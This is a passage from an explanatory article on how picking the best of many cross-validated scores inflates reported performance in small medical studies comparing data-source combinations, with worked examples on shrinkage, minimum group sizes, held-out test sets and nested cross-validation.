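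Random numbers lack the correlations of real measurements. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, kept those correlations by shuffling the class labels of real gene-expression data, from 62 tissue samples in a colon-cancer study and 102 in a prostate-cancer study. For each of 20 shuffles, they ran 124 variants of ten classification methods and recorded the lowest cross-validated error. The median of these lowest errors was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data.

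The inflation in the colon result may have been only about 4 points. That dataset had 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, so a model that always predicts "tumour" is wrong only 35% of the time, and the best-scoring model's true error may have been that low. The prostate classes were almost equal in size (52 and 50), so no model can have a true error below 49% on shuffled labels, and the inflation was at least 8 points.

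Boulesteix and Strobl also show that a small number of candidates produces much of the effect. When they fixed the number of genes and the method of choosing them, 16 variants remained, and the median lowest error was 34% for the colon data and 46% for the prostate data. This was 9 and 6 points below the median over all variants, which was 43% and 52%. Going from 16 candidates to 124 lowered the best error by another 3 and 5 points.

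Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation. An Experimental Evaluation*, went much further. They used a shortcut that calculates leave-one-out results without retraining the model for every case, which let them compare up to a million algorithms on 100 cases of noise:

| Number of algorithms | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
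| Best cross-validated accuracy | 61.9% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 85.6% |

The growth closely follows the normal formula. Dividing each excess over 50% by m(N), the expected maximum of N standard normals, gives the scores' apparent standard error, which is between 7.3 and 7.7 percentage points in all six columns. A fixed model tested on 100 cases would have a standard error of 5 points, so the cross-validated scores varied about 1.5 times as much. Using the fixed-model standard error in the formula may therefore underestimate the inflation in a small cross-validated comparison.

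### Sample size, features and leaks

The finding that the number of features made no difference seems to conflict with *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019), which also used noise. With the sample held at 100 cases, inflation grew as the number of features rose from 20 to 200. Across samples of 20 to 1,000 cases, ordinary cross-validation gave accuracies above 50% at every size, while nested cross-validation and a separate test set stayed close to 50%.

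The two experiments selected features at different stages of ordinary cross-validation. Vabalas and colleagues selected features on all the cases before dividing them into folds, so the test cases in each fold had already influenced the model. This leak is a more serious fault than picking the best of several properly cross-validated scores. With more noise features to pick from, it is easier to find some that happen to fit the test cases. Demircioğlu avoided the leak by selecting features only within the training part of each fold.

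Vabalas and colleagues tested the two faults separately. When they tuned inside the folds but still selected features on all cases, accuracy remained significantly above chance at every sample size. When they selected features inside the folds but tuned on all cases, accuracy fell almost to 50%. Logistic regression was then above chance at only 2% of the sample sizes, and the support vector machine at 56%. Most of the inflation in their ordinary cross-validation, including what remained at 1,000 cases, therefore probably came from selecting features on all cases. Choosing the best score alone should inflate accuracy less at that sample size.

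A review of 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy. The median study had 80 participants, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70. Picking the best of many scores would produce this pattern, but so would data leaks or a tendency to publish small studies only when the results are good. The review cannot separate these causes.

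Boulesteix and Strobl randomly removed up to 40% of the tissue samples and ran all 124 variants again with the real labels. The lowest error stayed at about 12–13% for the colon data and 5–6% for the prostate data. With less training data, each model gets worse, but the scores also get noisier, which lowers the minimum. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the best result would have concluded that the missing samples did not matter.

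### Is nested cross-validation worth its cost?

Nested cross-validation trains many more models than ordinary cross-validation. In the invented study, ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the 15 combinations trains 75 models. Nesting with five outer and five inner folds adds 380. The added computation is small for logistic regression on laboratory values but large for neural networks trained on scans.

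Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that nested cross-validation is usually unnecessary for choosing an algorithm. They compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets, using half of each dataset for selection and the other half for testing. Ordinary and nested cross-validation picked the same algorithm in 62% of cases, and in 71% when choosing among only the three strongest algorithms. On average, the two picks differed in test accuracy by less than the error of the nested estimate. This is a lenient standard for small datasets, where an estimate can easily be off by several percentage points, but on datasets with at least 2,000 cases the two methods agreed more often: 71% of the time with all 12 algorithms and 80% with the strongest three.

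Wainer and Cawley's argument concerns the choice of algorithm, not the published score. They state that the ordinary score is too high, and they limit their advice to practitioners who want a good classifier for a particular problem. They exclude scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. This exclusion is justified, because gradient boosting, which had the most settings to tune, ranked first by the ordinary scores but third by the nested ones.

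Cawley and Talbot had earlier measured the inflation on similar data, tuning two settings of a single algorithm on 13 benchmark datasets. Tuning once on all the cases, instead of separately in each training part, made the reported error rate 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points too low. The largest gap was on a breast-cancer dataset, where the reported error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. That gap is small compared with the radiomics results, but it could easily have decided which algorithm looked best, because three algorithms that they compared without this fault were within 0.22 points of each other on the same dataset.

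In *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation*, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) provide a second case against nesting. They used records of 41,121 hospital visits to predict deaths in hospital. Nested cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.814, and the other forms gave 0.818 to 0.821. All were slightly below the AUC on a held-out fifth of the visits, so there was no inflation for nesting to remove. They judged that the benefit of nesting did not justify the extra work.

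However, their data allowed little inflation. The visits used for cross-validation included about 3,500 deaths, which makes the standard error of an AUC about 0.004. The candidates were logistic regressions that differed mainly in how strongly they penalised large coefficients, so their errors must have been almost identical. Wilimitis and Walsh note the large sample and the small number of configurations, but still recommend nesting when features are numerous relative to cases or when researchers try many algorithms and settings. Comparing 15 input combinations on 80 patients is much closer to those conditions than to their example.

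Demircioğlu tested whether the disagreement came from the data by repeating the radiomics experiment on 110 of the datasets that Wainer and Cawley used. AUC was inflated by 0.008, compared with up to 0.128 in radiomics. The code and general design were the same, so the kind of data clearly matters a lot.

The 110 datasets differed in several ways at once, though. They had few features, some had thousands of cases, and they were easier to predict, with a mean AUC of 0.89 instead of 0.66. A strong signal reduces inflation partly because scores vary less when they are close to 1. For 100 patients, 40 of them positive, raising the true AUC from 0.66 to 0.89 lowers the standard error by about a third. A strong signal can also let good configurations score further above bad ones. Demircioğlu also cites simulations by Subramanian and Simon, who found inflation even with few features when the signal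 was weak.

Demircioğlu also tested fewer candidates on the 110 datasets, leaving out feature selection because the datasets had so few features. This removed 18 combinations of ranking method and feature limit for every algorithm, which may explain some of the drop from 0.128 to 0.008.

Rao and colleagues found that choosing the best of many algorithms inflated accuracy even on datasets with few features. They took five benchmark datasets with 6 to 32 features, chose the best of 1,000 algorithms on half of the cases, and tested it on the other half. The accuracy estimated on the first half was 3.4 to 13.0 percentage points too high, with the largest error for the smallest dataset, which had only 110 cases.

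The evidence for and against ordinary cross-validation is therefore compatible. It is often good enough for choosing between a few algorithms with few settings, especially when there are thousands of cases. But the winning score is a poor estimate to publish when there are few cases, the signal is weak and many combinations are tried. Small medical comparisons often meet all three conditions, and for them nested cross-validation or a held-out test set is worth the extra effort.

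### From algorithms to input combinations

These experiments varied algorithms, features and settings, but did not compare whole data sources, such as scans alone against scans plus notes. The brain-tumour comparison described earlier did vary its inputs, and its best early-fusion model did worse on new data. But it observed only one drop after one selection, and that selection also covered the number of image slices and other choices, so it does not measure the average inflation from choosing inputs.

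Experiments on choosing individual features come closest. Rao and colleagues generated 100 cases of noise and used cross-validation to pick four features, adding one at a time. The selected features had an average accuracy of 59.2% when there were eight to pick from and 70.6% when there were 128. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (2014) studies the same problem in chemistry models that predict a compound's properties from its structure. In its simulations, the outer scores of nested cross-validation showed no selection bias, but the inner scores, which guided the selection, were too biased to trust.

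Rao and colleagues also describe a case from their own work that resembles adding a data source. They built a classifier that used 14 features to find polyps on colon scans. In cross-validation it found 94% of the polyps with four false alarms per image, and it did almost as well on newly collected data. They then made 20 more features available, mostly statistical summaries with less medical reasoning behind them. The new best-scoring classifier, which also used 14 features, found every polyp in cross-validation with a similar number of false alarms. It did significantly worse on test data, but they do not say by how much.

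Inflation has the same cause whatever the candidates are, and nested cross-validation works the same way for input combinations, as long as it selects the inputs again in each outer fold.

The measured amounts apply less well to other studies. An inflation of 0.092 came from at least 72 configurations, and a study with four data sources may have only 15 combinations. The inflation will be lower still if the combinations make similar errors or one is clearly the best. But researchers who tune several algorithms for every combination can easily have more candidates than Demircioğlu had.

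Comparisons between input combinations can also be unfair, because larger combinations often have more settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of an algorithm, with one setting shared by all the inputs, to a flexible version with a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with ideal settings it is at least as good. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs, the flexible version had the better selection score, but its error on test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. It was significantly better on only one of the 13 benchmarks. When each input has its own setting, every added data source adds settings to tune, so larger combinations can score higher in cross-validation simply because the extra tuning fits more of the noise.

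## Combinations scored on very few cases

In the invented study, the researchers score all 15 combinations on the same 80 patients, and the calculations so far gave every combination the same standard error. In many real comparisons, some inputs are available for fewer patients than others. Nearly every patient may have laboratory values, while fewer have scans and only a handful also have gene expression data. If researchers score each combination on whichever patients have its inputs, they may test one on 200 cases and another on 15. The combinations with the fewest cases then have the largest chance errors, so they are the most likely to come first by luck.

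### Why small groups fill both ends of a ranking

Suppose that 15 combinations all have a true accuracy of 70%. Researchers score 12 of them on 200 cases each and the other three on 15 cases each. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points with 200 cases and 11.8 with 15. To reach 80%, a combination with 200 cases has to get at least 160 right, while one with 15 cases needs only 12. The binomial probabilities are 0.0009 and 0.297. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one combination reaches 80% is:

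- for the three combinations with 15 cases, 1 − (1 − 0.297)³ = 65%
- for the 12 combinations with 200 cases, 1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹² = 1%

The small groups are also more likely to produce very low scores. The chance that at least one combination scores 60% or lower is 62% for the three small groups and 2% for the 12 large ones. The small groups are a fifth of the candidates, but one of them comes first in about two-thirds of such studies, and one comes last about as often.

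The three small groups may well consist of the same 15 patients. If so, the combinations' errors are correlated. In the extreme case that all three combinations make identical errors, the chance that one reaches 80% falls from 65% to 30%, which is still far above 1%. A combination scored on a small group can also rank first when it is worse than the others. If the three each had a true accuracy of 65% and their scores were independent, at least one would still reach 80% in 43% of studies.

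League tables of hospitals have the same problem. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) re-analysed the death rates of 152 NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, after a newspaper had named the hospitals with the highest and lowest mortality. The rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, a pattern that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre had described. A simple way to check for this pattern when comparing input combinations is to plot each combination's score against its number of cases. If the scores spread out as the number of cases falls, much of the ranking is probably noise.

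### Which cases to score on

Sources go missing for many reasons. The review *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (2025) lists high costs, safety concerns, faulty sensors, corrupted data and patients dropping out. Researchers with incomplete data have four main choices:

| Choice of cases | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score each combination on all cases that have its inputs | Uses the most real data for each combination | Unequal standard errors, and different patients for different combinations |
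| Score every combination on the common case set | Same patients and equal numbers | Few cases, who may not be typical |
| Train on all cases, but score on the common case set | More training data | The test cases are still few, and training sets may be unequal |
| Fill in the missing inputs and score on all cases | Every case counts | The score depends partly on the filling |

*Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) uses data on 20,000 adults from MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. All of them had structured data, such as diagnoses and laboratory results. About 65% had discharge summaries, 64% had radiology reports and only 7% had chest X-ray images. Since each of these three other sources can be present or absent, a patient can have any of eight combinations of sources.

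Liang and colleagues trained one system that accepts any pattern, and used it to predict outcomes including return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives their results for each exact pattern. The last two columns, summed from their counts, show how many patients have at least the listed sources, because a model that uses only structured data and X-rays can also be tested on patients who have reports and summaries.

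| Sources | Patients with exactly these | Readmitted | AUC (test patients) | Patients with at least these | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 4,734 | 13.4% | 0.723 (928) | 20,000 | 13.7% |
| Structured, reports | 2,222 | 8.7% | 0.820 (466) | 12,793 | 14.0% |
| Structured, summaries | 2,468 | 12.7% | 0.665 (499) | 12,970 | 14.7% |
| Structured, summaries, reports | 9,209 | 14.4% | 0.809 (1,836) | 10,502 | 15.2% |
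| Structured, X-rays | 5 | 100% | none (1) | 1,367 | 20.6% |
| Structured, X-rays, reports | 69 | 11.6% | 0.250 (16) | 1,362 | 20.3% |
| Structured, X-rays, summaries | 0 | none | none (0) | 1,293 | 20.7% |
| All four | 1,293 | 20.7% | 0.822 (254) | 1,293 | 20.7% |

Even with 20,000 patients, one pattern has no cases and two have very few. The AUC of 0.250 comes from only 16 people, so it is weak evidence that the model ranks patients backwards. Liang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.122 for the same group, which, combined with the AUC, implies that only two of the 16 were readmitted, unless some predictions were tied. With two readmitted patients, the AUC is calculated from just 28 pairs, each made up of one patient who was readmitted and one who was not. Moving one of the two readmitted patients from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUC by 0.5.

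Grouping patients by exactly which data sources they have makes the groups needlessly small. For example, no patient has structured data, X-rays and summaries but no report, yet researchers could test that combination on the 1,293 patients who have all four sources by ignoring their reports.

### Different inputs, different patients

The second problem, that the patients differ, remains even in larger groups. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so the presence of a source is related to the outcome. In the MIMIC-IV data, 20.7% of patients with all four sources were readmitted, compared with 13.3% of everyone else. Which sources a patient has also depends partly on how the data were collected, rather than on doctors' decisions. The X-ray database covers only the years 2011 to 2016, and only patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department.

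If researchers score each combination on all patients who have its inputs, these differences affect the scores. For example, a model that predicts no readmission for every patient is right for 86% of the 20,000 patients with structured data, but for only 79% of the 1,367 who also have X-rays. Adding X-rays would appear to lower accuracy by seven percentage points, even though this model uses no inputs.

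The AUC does not depend directly on how common the outcome is, but it does depend on how hard the patients are to tell apart. In the table, the AUC is 0.820 for patients with structured data and reports, and 0.665 for those with structured data and summaries. These two groups contain entirely different people, so the gap doesn't show that reports are more useful than summaries. The AUC for structured data alone is 0.058 higher than for structured data with summaries, but this doesn't show that summaries do harm, because the patients differ and the standard error of the gap is about 0.05.

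More data does not remove the bias that comes from treating an unrepresentative sample as random. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this with user ratings of chatbot responses in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias stayed the same and the 95% intervals narrowed, so the intervals contained the true value less often.

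Scoring every combination on the common case set makes the scores comparable. It also reduces the inflation, because the scores' errors are then more strongly correlated. However, the common case set can be small. The lung-cancer study mentioned earlier had only 80 complete cases, and in the MIMIC-IV data the common case set is 6.5% of the cohort. The results also apply only to patients like those in the set, who in the MIMIC-IV data are readmitted more often than most. The combination that scores best among them may not be the best for everyone, so researchers should at least compare the outcome rate of the complete cases with that of the rest.

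A single scarce source often accounts for most of the lost cases. In the MIMIC-IV data, dropping X-rays raises the number of patients with every remaining input from 1,293 to 10,502. Researchers could compare combinations of structured data, summaries and reports on the 10,502 patients, and assess the value of X-rays separately on the 1,293. The two rankings should not be merged, but the first is much more precise than a single ranking of all combinations would be.

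### Using the incomplete cases

Patients with missing data sources can still contribute to training. *SurvBoard* (Wissel, Janakarajan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 28 cancer datasets for models that predict survival from clinical data and several kinds of molecular measurement. It allows incomplete cases in training but excludes them from every test set, because a model that needs all the sources cannot make predictions for them, so its score would not be comparable with those of other models.

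The extra training cases made all the deep learning models that Wissel and colleagues tested this way significantly better at ranking patients by risk. A penalised linear model did not become significantly better at ranking, but its predicted survival probabilities became more accurate. Adding training cases does not enlarge the test set, however. Wissel and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed considerably between repetitions of cross-validation, especially in datasets with few deaths.

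Training on all available cases can also make inputs harder to compare. Suppose 300 patients have notes but only 80 have gene expression data. A model that uses notes alone can train on nearly four times as many patients as one that uses both. If it scores higher, the reason may be the additional patients and not the notes. This doesn't matter to a hospital that wants the best model it can build today, but to find out whether gene expression adds information, researchers also need to train the competing combinations on the same patients.

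The remaining choice is to fill in missing inputs, for example with zeros or the average of the other patients. Every combination is then scored on every patient, but a "model with X-rays" would make 93% of its MIMIC-IV predictions without an X-ray. Its score measures how good the predictions would be if doctors continued to order X-rays as they do now. It is a poor measure of how much an X-ray improves predictions for patients who have one.

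How missing data are filled in also matters. Liang and colleagues obtained a readmission AUC of 0.680 by filling in averages and 0.706 by filling in zeros and marking them as missing. Merging the sources in a way that accounts for which ones are missing raised the AUC to 0.735, and further additions brought the full system to 0.773. A missing source can therefore be informative in itself.

If doctors X-ray the sickest patients, adding X-rays to a model's inputs can improve its score even if the model uses nothing in the image, because having an X-ray is itself a sign of severe illness. This can mislead comparisons of input combinations. Researchers can check for it by replacing the X-ray with a yes-or-no marker for whether the patient had one. If most of the gain remains, that part did not come from the image.

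Filling in missing inputs can also put a source at a disadvantage when few cases have it. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) used placeholder values for missing inputs in lung and kidney data. Adding imaging and gene activity to the clinical data improved results only slightly and inconsistently, and generally made them more variable. The paper suggests that the clinical data, the only source available for everyone, were already highly predictive. The combined models held up better when the researchers removed the tumour-stage variables, so the other sources did contain some relevant information.

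If the common case set is large enough, researchers can also hide sources that the patients do have. *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark of six ways of merging medical inputs, hides parts of the data according to a fixed rule, so every model has the same gaps for the same patient. Differences between the scores then cannot come from different patients. However, the rule does not depend on how ill a patient is, so it does not reproduce the reasons sources are missing in hospitals.

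### Shrinking the scores of small groups

Researchers sometimes have to report a combination that only a few cases can test, for instance because a funder wants to know about gene expression or a hospital already owns a scanner. The raw score is then a poor estimate. *Shrinkage* usually gives a better one by moving each score towards an average, and it moves a score further when that score is based on fewer cases.

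The simplest version assumes that the true performances of the combinations vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, and that each score has a known standard error s. The estimate is

estimate = μ + w × (score − μ), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is the fraction of the score's deviation from the mean that is kept. It is close to 1 when the standard error is small compared with the true differences between combinations, and close to 0 when the standard error is much larger than those differences.

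If the mean accuracy is 70% and the true spread is 5 percentage points, τ² is 0.0025. With 15 cases, s² is 0.21/15 = 0.0140 and the weight is 0.15. With 200 cases, s² is 0.00105 and the weight is 0.70. If two combinations both score 80%, the estimate is 71.5% for the one with 15 cases and 77.0% for the one with 200. A combination that scores 76% on 200 cases has an estimate of 74.2%, so it ranks above the one that scored 80% on 15. A combination that gets all 15 cases right has an estimate of only 74.5%.

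The true spread, τ, has to be estimated from the data. Suppose the scores on 200 cases have a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 0.0036. If the errors are independent, sampling noise explains 0.00105 of that variance, leaving 0.00255, which gives a τ of about 5 points. When the scores vary no more than noise would predict, the estimate of τ is zero and every combination gets the same value, which would be correct for the 15 equally good combinations above.

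Estimating the standard error from a small group's own score can spoil the shrinkage calculation. A combination that gets 15 out of 15 right then has an estimated standard error of zero, so its score does not shrink at all. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, avoid this by pooling the noise estimate across all groups and dividing it by each group's number of cases. They found that intervals based on separate estimates for each group too often failed to contain the true value.

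Overlap between the combinations also matters. If they share patients, part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and does not add to the differences between them. When the correlation between the errors is 0.7, only 30% of the noise variance contributes to those differences. Subtracting all the noise variance makes the true spread look too small and shrinks the scores too much.

There is good evidence that shrinkage works on average. Clinical trials often report treatment effects for 10 to 30 subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites a comparison of identical large trials in which shrunken estimates could predict results better than standard ones. But shrinking scores toward a single overall average is crude for input combinations, because scans plus notes should resemble other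 combinations that contain scans or notes.

### Borrowing from similar combinations

Recent methods use such similarities. Researchers developed them to evaluate one AI model on many groups of people, and these groups shrink quickly as their descriptions get more detailed. Herlihy and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80.

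In an early attempt, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (*Model-based metrics*, 2021) fitted a statistical model to all the patients' risk scores, used it to simulate scores for each group, and calculated the AUC from the simulated scores. They advised going back to the group's own result if the model described the data worse than a simple curve drawn separately for each group.

Herlihy and colleagues instead predict the performance figures directly with a regression. Every group has a set of features: one for each characteristic, such as being over 80, one for the exact group, and optional ones for other relevant facts, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. The regression minimises

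Σ (predicted score − raw score)² / s² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

Dividing by s² gives precise scores more influence. The penalty λ controls how much the scores shrink. When λ is zero, the regression can reproduce every raw score because it has a feature for each exact group. When λ is very large, every group gets the same average. Herlihy and colleagues use cross-validation to choose a value in between.

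They tested this on 32 groups defined by race, age and sex, treating results from nearly 74,000 hospital admissions as the true values and repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older and simpler forms of shrinkage, including the weight formula above, did about as well. The regression's main advantages are that it can use additional information and gives reliable confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than those for the raw scores. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still but too often failed to include the true value.

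Input combinations fit this scheme, with sources in place of personal characteristics. The 15 combinations in the invented study need four features to mark which sources are present and 15 to mark the exact combination. The estimate for scans plus gene expression then draws on every other combination that includes either source. However, the published tests do not cover this use. They involve separate groups of people, whereas input combinations usually share patients.

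*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure but sets the amount of shrinkage differently. It models each group's performance as the sum of an effect shared by everybody, one for each characteristic, one for each pair of characteristics, and so on up to one for the exact group. Each kind of effect has its own spread, so if age matters a lot and sex hardly at all, the method shrinks differences between the sexes more than differences between age groups.

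Khodak and colleagues choose the spreads using a formula, published by the statistician Charles Stein in 1981, that estimates the error of the shrunken scores without held-out data. The formula penalises too much shrinkage by measuring how far the shrunken scores are from the raw ones, and too little by measuring how much they change when the raw scores change. Avoiding held-out data is useful when cases are scarce, because cross-validation would divide already small groups further.

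SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression and the other alternatives on patient and census records, with the largest gains for small groups. On speech-recognition data it did about as well as an older form of shrinkage. Most of its benefit came from the shared effect and the effects of single characteristics, and adding effects for pairs of characteristics helped little or not at all. If input combinations behave the same way, a simple sum of source effects may be enough. Khodak and colleagues point out that their model can handle overlapping groups if it includes the correlations between the scores.

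Kawano and colleagues tested how much the choice of shrinkage target matters. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. The raw scores had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards one common average hardly helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the method also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each type of task belonged to.

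To choose between smoothing models when the true scores are unknown, Kawano and colleagues divide the cases in each group into folds, fit each model without one fold, and compare its estimates with the raw scores in that fold. Comparing estimates with raw scores from the same cases would favor the raw scores, because they would match themselves perfectly. The raw scores in the held-out fold are very noisy, which makes every method look worse than it is, so Kawano and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise. They also correct for the errors that all the folds share because the folds come from the same sample.

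They tried this on ratings of chatbot responses in 63 groups, with about 108 ratings in each. Over 100 repeated samples, their score picked smoothing models about as well as setting aside half of the data for validation did. Only their score gave an estimate of the remaining error that was close to the true value. The other methods' estimates were several times too high. In the one sample that the paper describes in detail, the score ranked all seven candidates correctly but estimated the winner's error at 1.09 points, when its actual average error was 1.53. Part of that gap may again be inflation, since the winner had the best of seven scores.

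### When a small group really is different

Shrinkage is more accurate on average because most extreme scores in small groups are luck, but it is less accurate for combinations that really are extreme. Suppose a combination tested on 15 cases has a true accuracy of 85%. With the weight of 0.15 from the example, its estimate averages 72.3%, almost 13 points too low. Hull and Kolesár (2026) explain in *Shrink Responsibly* that shrinkage understates true outliers in exchange for less noise overall. They advise against it when the question is about one particular unit rather than many decisions at once. By the same reasoning, researchers who planned from the start to evaluate only scans plus gene expression should report that combination's raw score with an interval.

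The MIMIC-IV data contain an example, although it concerns an outcome rate rather than a model's performance. All five patients with only structured data and X-rays were readmitted. At the overall readmission rate of 13.7%, this would happen about once in 20,000 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation. These patients had an X-ray but no report or summary, and the unknown reason for that is probably connected with their readmission. The readmission rates of the five large patterns have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Shrinkage based on that spread would reduce the 100% rate to 19%.

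The simple formula can also cause a more systematic error, because it assumes that a combination's true performance is unrelated to its standard error. Hull and Kolesár warn that this assumption can fail for schools, because good schools may attract more pupils and so have more precise scores. Input combinations probably have the opposite problem, because those with many sources have the fewest complete patients and may also perform best. Shrinking their scores towards the average of all the combinations would then hide the improvement the study was meant to find. It is safer to shrink each one towards a value predicted from its sources, as the regression methods do.

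Intervals around shrunken scores can be badly wrong too. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) simulated mathematics scores for small groups of pupils in ten American states at a time. With a standard shrinkage method, the 95% intervals contained the true average only 72% of the time when the states were similar, and 50% when they were not. A more flexible method, which decides separately for each characteristic how much to borrow from other states, reached 93% in both cases. But in the dissimilar states its estimates were off by 10.7 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the standard method.

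Shrinkage also makes groups look more alike. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards finding less disparity. Herlihy and colleagues add that wide, overlapping intervals should be taken to mean that the samples are too small, not that the groups perform equally. A table of shrunken scores that all lie between 70% and 74% is therefore not evidence that the choice of inputs is unimportant. Readers also need to see the raw score and number of cases for each combination alongside the shrunken scores.

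### Setting a minimum size

Official statistics often omit results for small groups. According to Yavuz and Kaplan, the main national school assessment in the United States publishes an average only for groups of at least 62 pupils. That minimum is meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds, requires 30 pupils from at least five schools.

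These limits do not carry over directly to input combinations, where the differences of interest are often small. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points with 62 cases and 8.4 with 30. It is better to start from the precision that the comparison needs. The required number of cases is p(1−p)/s², where p is the true accuracy and s is the desired standard error. If the true accuracy is 70%, a standard error of 5 points requires 84 cases and one of 3 points requires 233. Researchers should choose the limit before they see any scores, so that they cannot move it to keep a favourite combination in the ranking.

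For the AUC, the minimum number of cases has to apply to the smaller outcome group. SurvBoard accepts only datasets with at least 100 complete cases, including at least ten deaths and a death rate of at least 5%. That minimum is enough to calculate a score, but not to rank combinations with similar scores. With ten positive and 90 negative cases, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of almost 0.10. In five-fold cross-validation, each test fold would contain two of the ten positives.

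Leaving small groups out altogether also hides information. In some years, the American assessment published no average for American Indian and Alaska Native pupils in more than 40 states. A study that drops every combination with few cases may lead readers to think that nobody tried the expensive sources. It is better to keep these combinations in the report but out of the ranking, and to give the raw count with an exact interval calculated from the binomial distribution rather than the normal approximation.

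The exact 95% interval is 52% to 96% for 12 correct out of 15, and 74% to 85% for 160 out of 200. Both results are 80% accurate, but the first is compatible with a model that is barely better than a coin toss. The exact interval also works for perfect scores, for which the usual standard error is zero. For the five out of five patients who were readmitted, it is 48% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an approximation that Liang and colleagues used for their readmission rates, is 57% to 100%.

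## Choosing a combination and scoring it on separate cases

A score is free of selection luck only if it comes from patients who had no influence on the choice of inputs. Researchers can arrange this by treating every step from receiving the data to finishing the model as part of training, including trying all 15 combinations and picking one. Cawley and Talbot's general rule is that researchers should redo the selection on every new sample to which they fit a model.

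### A single held-out test set

In the invented study, the researchers could use a held-out test set as follows:

1. Before scoring anything, set some patients aside at random, with the same share of positives as in the rest.
2. Cross-validate all 15 combinations on the remaining patients and pick the one with the highest score.
3. Train a model with that combination on all the remaining patients.
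4. Score this model once on the patients set aside, and publish that score.
5. For actual use, train the same combination again on everybody.

With five folds, this means fitting 77 models: 75 for the cross-validation, one for the test and one for use. The method works even when people choose the combination by judgement, such as by weighing a small gain in AUC against the price of a scan. Nested cross-validation, however, needs a rule that a computer can repeat in every fold.

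The test set is too small to give a precise score. A fifth of the 80 patients is 16 people, five positive and 11 negative, who form only 55 pairs of one positive and one negative patient. Moving one positive patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 0.20. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error at a true AUC of 0.70 is 0.15, so the score could easily be anywhere between 0.40 and 1.00, which makes it hard to distinguish a useless model from an excellent one. Setting aside half of the patients lowers the standard error only to 0.09 and leaves just 40 people for training and choosing a combination.

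An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, showed how much a model's scores can depend on which patients are used for training and which for testing. They trained models to tell high-grade from low-grade meningiomas, tumours of the brain's lining, using MRI scans from 258 patients. They randomly split the patients 1,000 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. In one split, the cross-validated AUC in the training part was 0.882 and the test AUC was 0.667. In another, they were 0.709 and 0.911. These are extreme examples, and the average gap was 0.054, but a team that splits its data once cannot know whether its split is typical or extreme. When one score is higher, the other also tends to be lower, because putting more of the easy patients in the training part leaves more of the hard ones in the test part.

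With half as many patients, the average gap grew to 0.092. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* reports that even with 700 breast-cancer patients, how the data were split biased the results for models using several combinations of scan features and clinical data.

A held-out test set works well when there are thousands of patients. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) reports that estimating the AUC with a standard error of 0.025 requires 144 positive patients if the true AUC is 0.72 and 30% of patients are positive. The test set would then need 480 patients, a fifth of a dataset of 2,400.

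### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation gives every patient a turn in the test set. With five outer and five inner folds, the procedure for the invented study is:

1. Divide the 80 patients into five outer folds of 16, each with five positives.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 64 patients into five inner folds of 12 or 13, each with four positives.
3. Cross-validate all 15 combinations on the inner folds.
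4. Choose the combination with the highest inner score.
5. Train a model with that combination on all 64 patients.
6. Score it on the 16 patients set aside.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer folds, and average the five outer scores.

Each outer fold requires 15 × 5 = 75 models to choose a combination and one more to refit it, so the five folds require 380. Making the final model requires another 76, for a total of 456. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer models because it uses the four remaining outer folds as the inner folds. It requires K²C + K + 1 models for K folds and C combinations, or 381 here.

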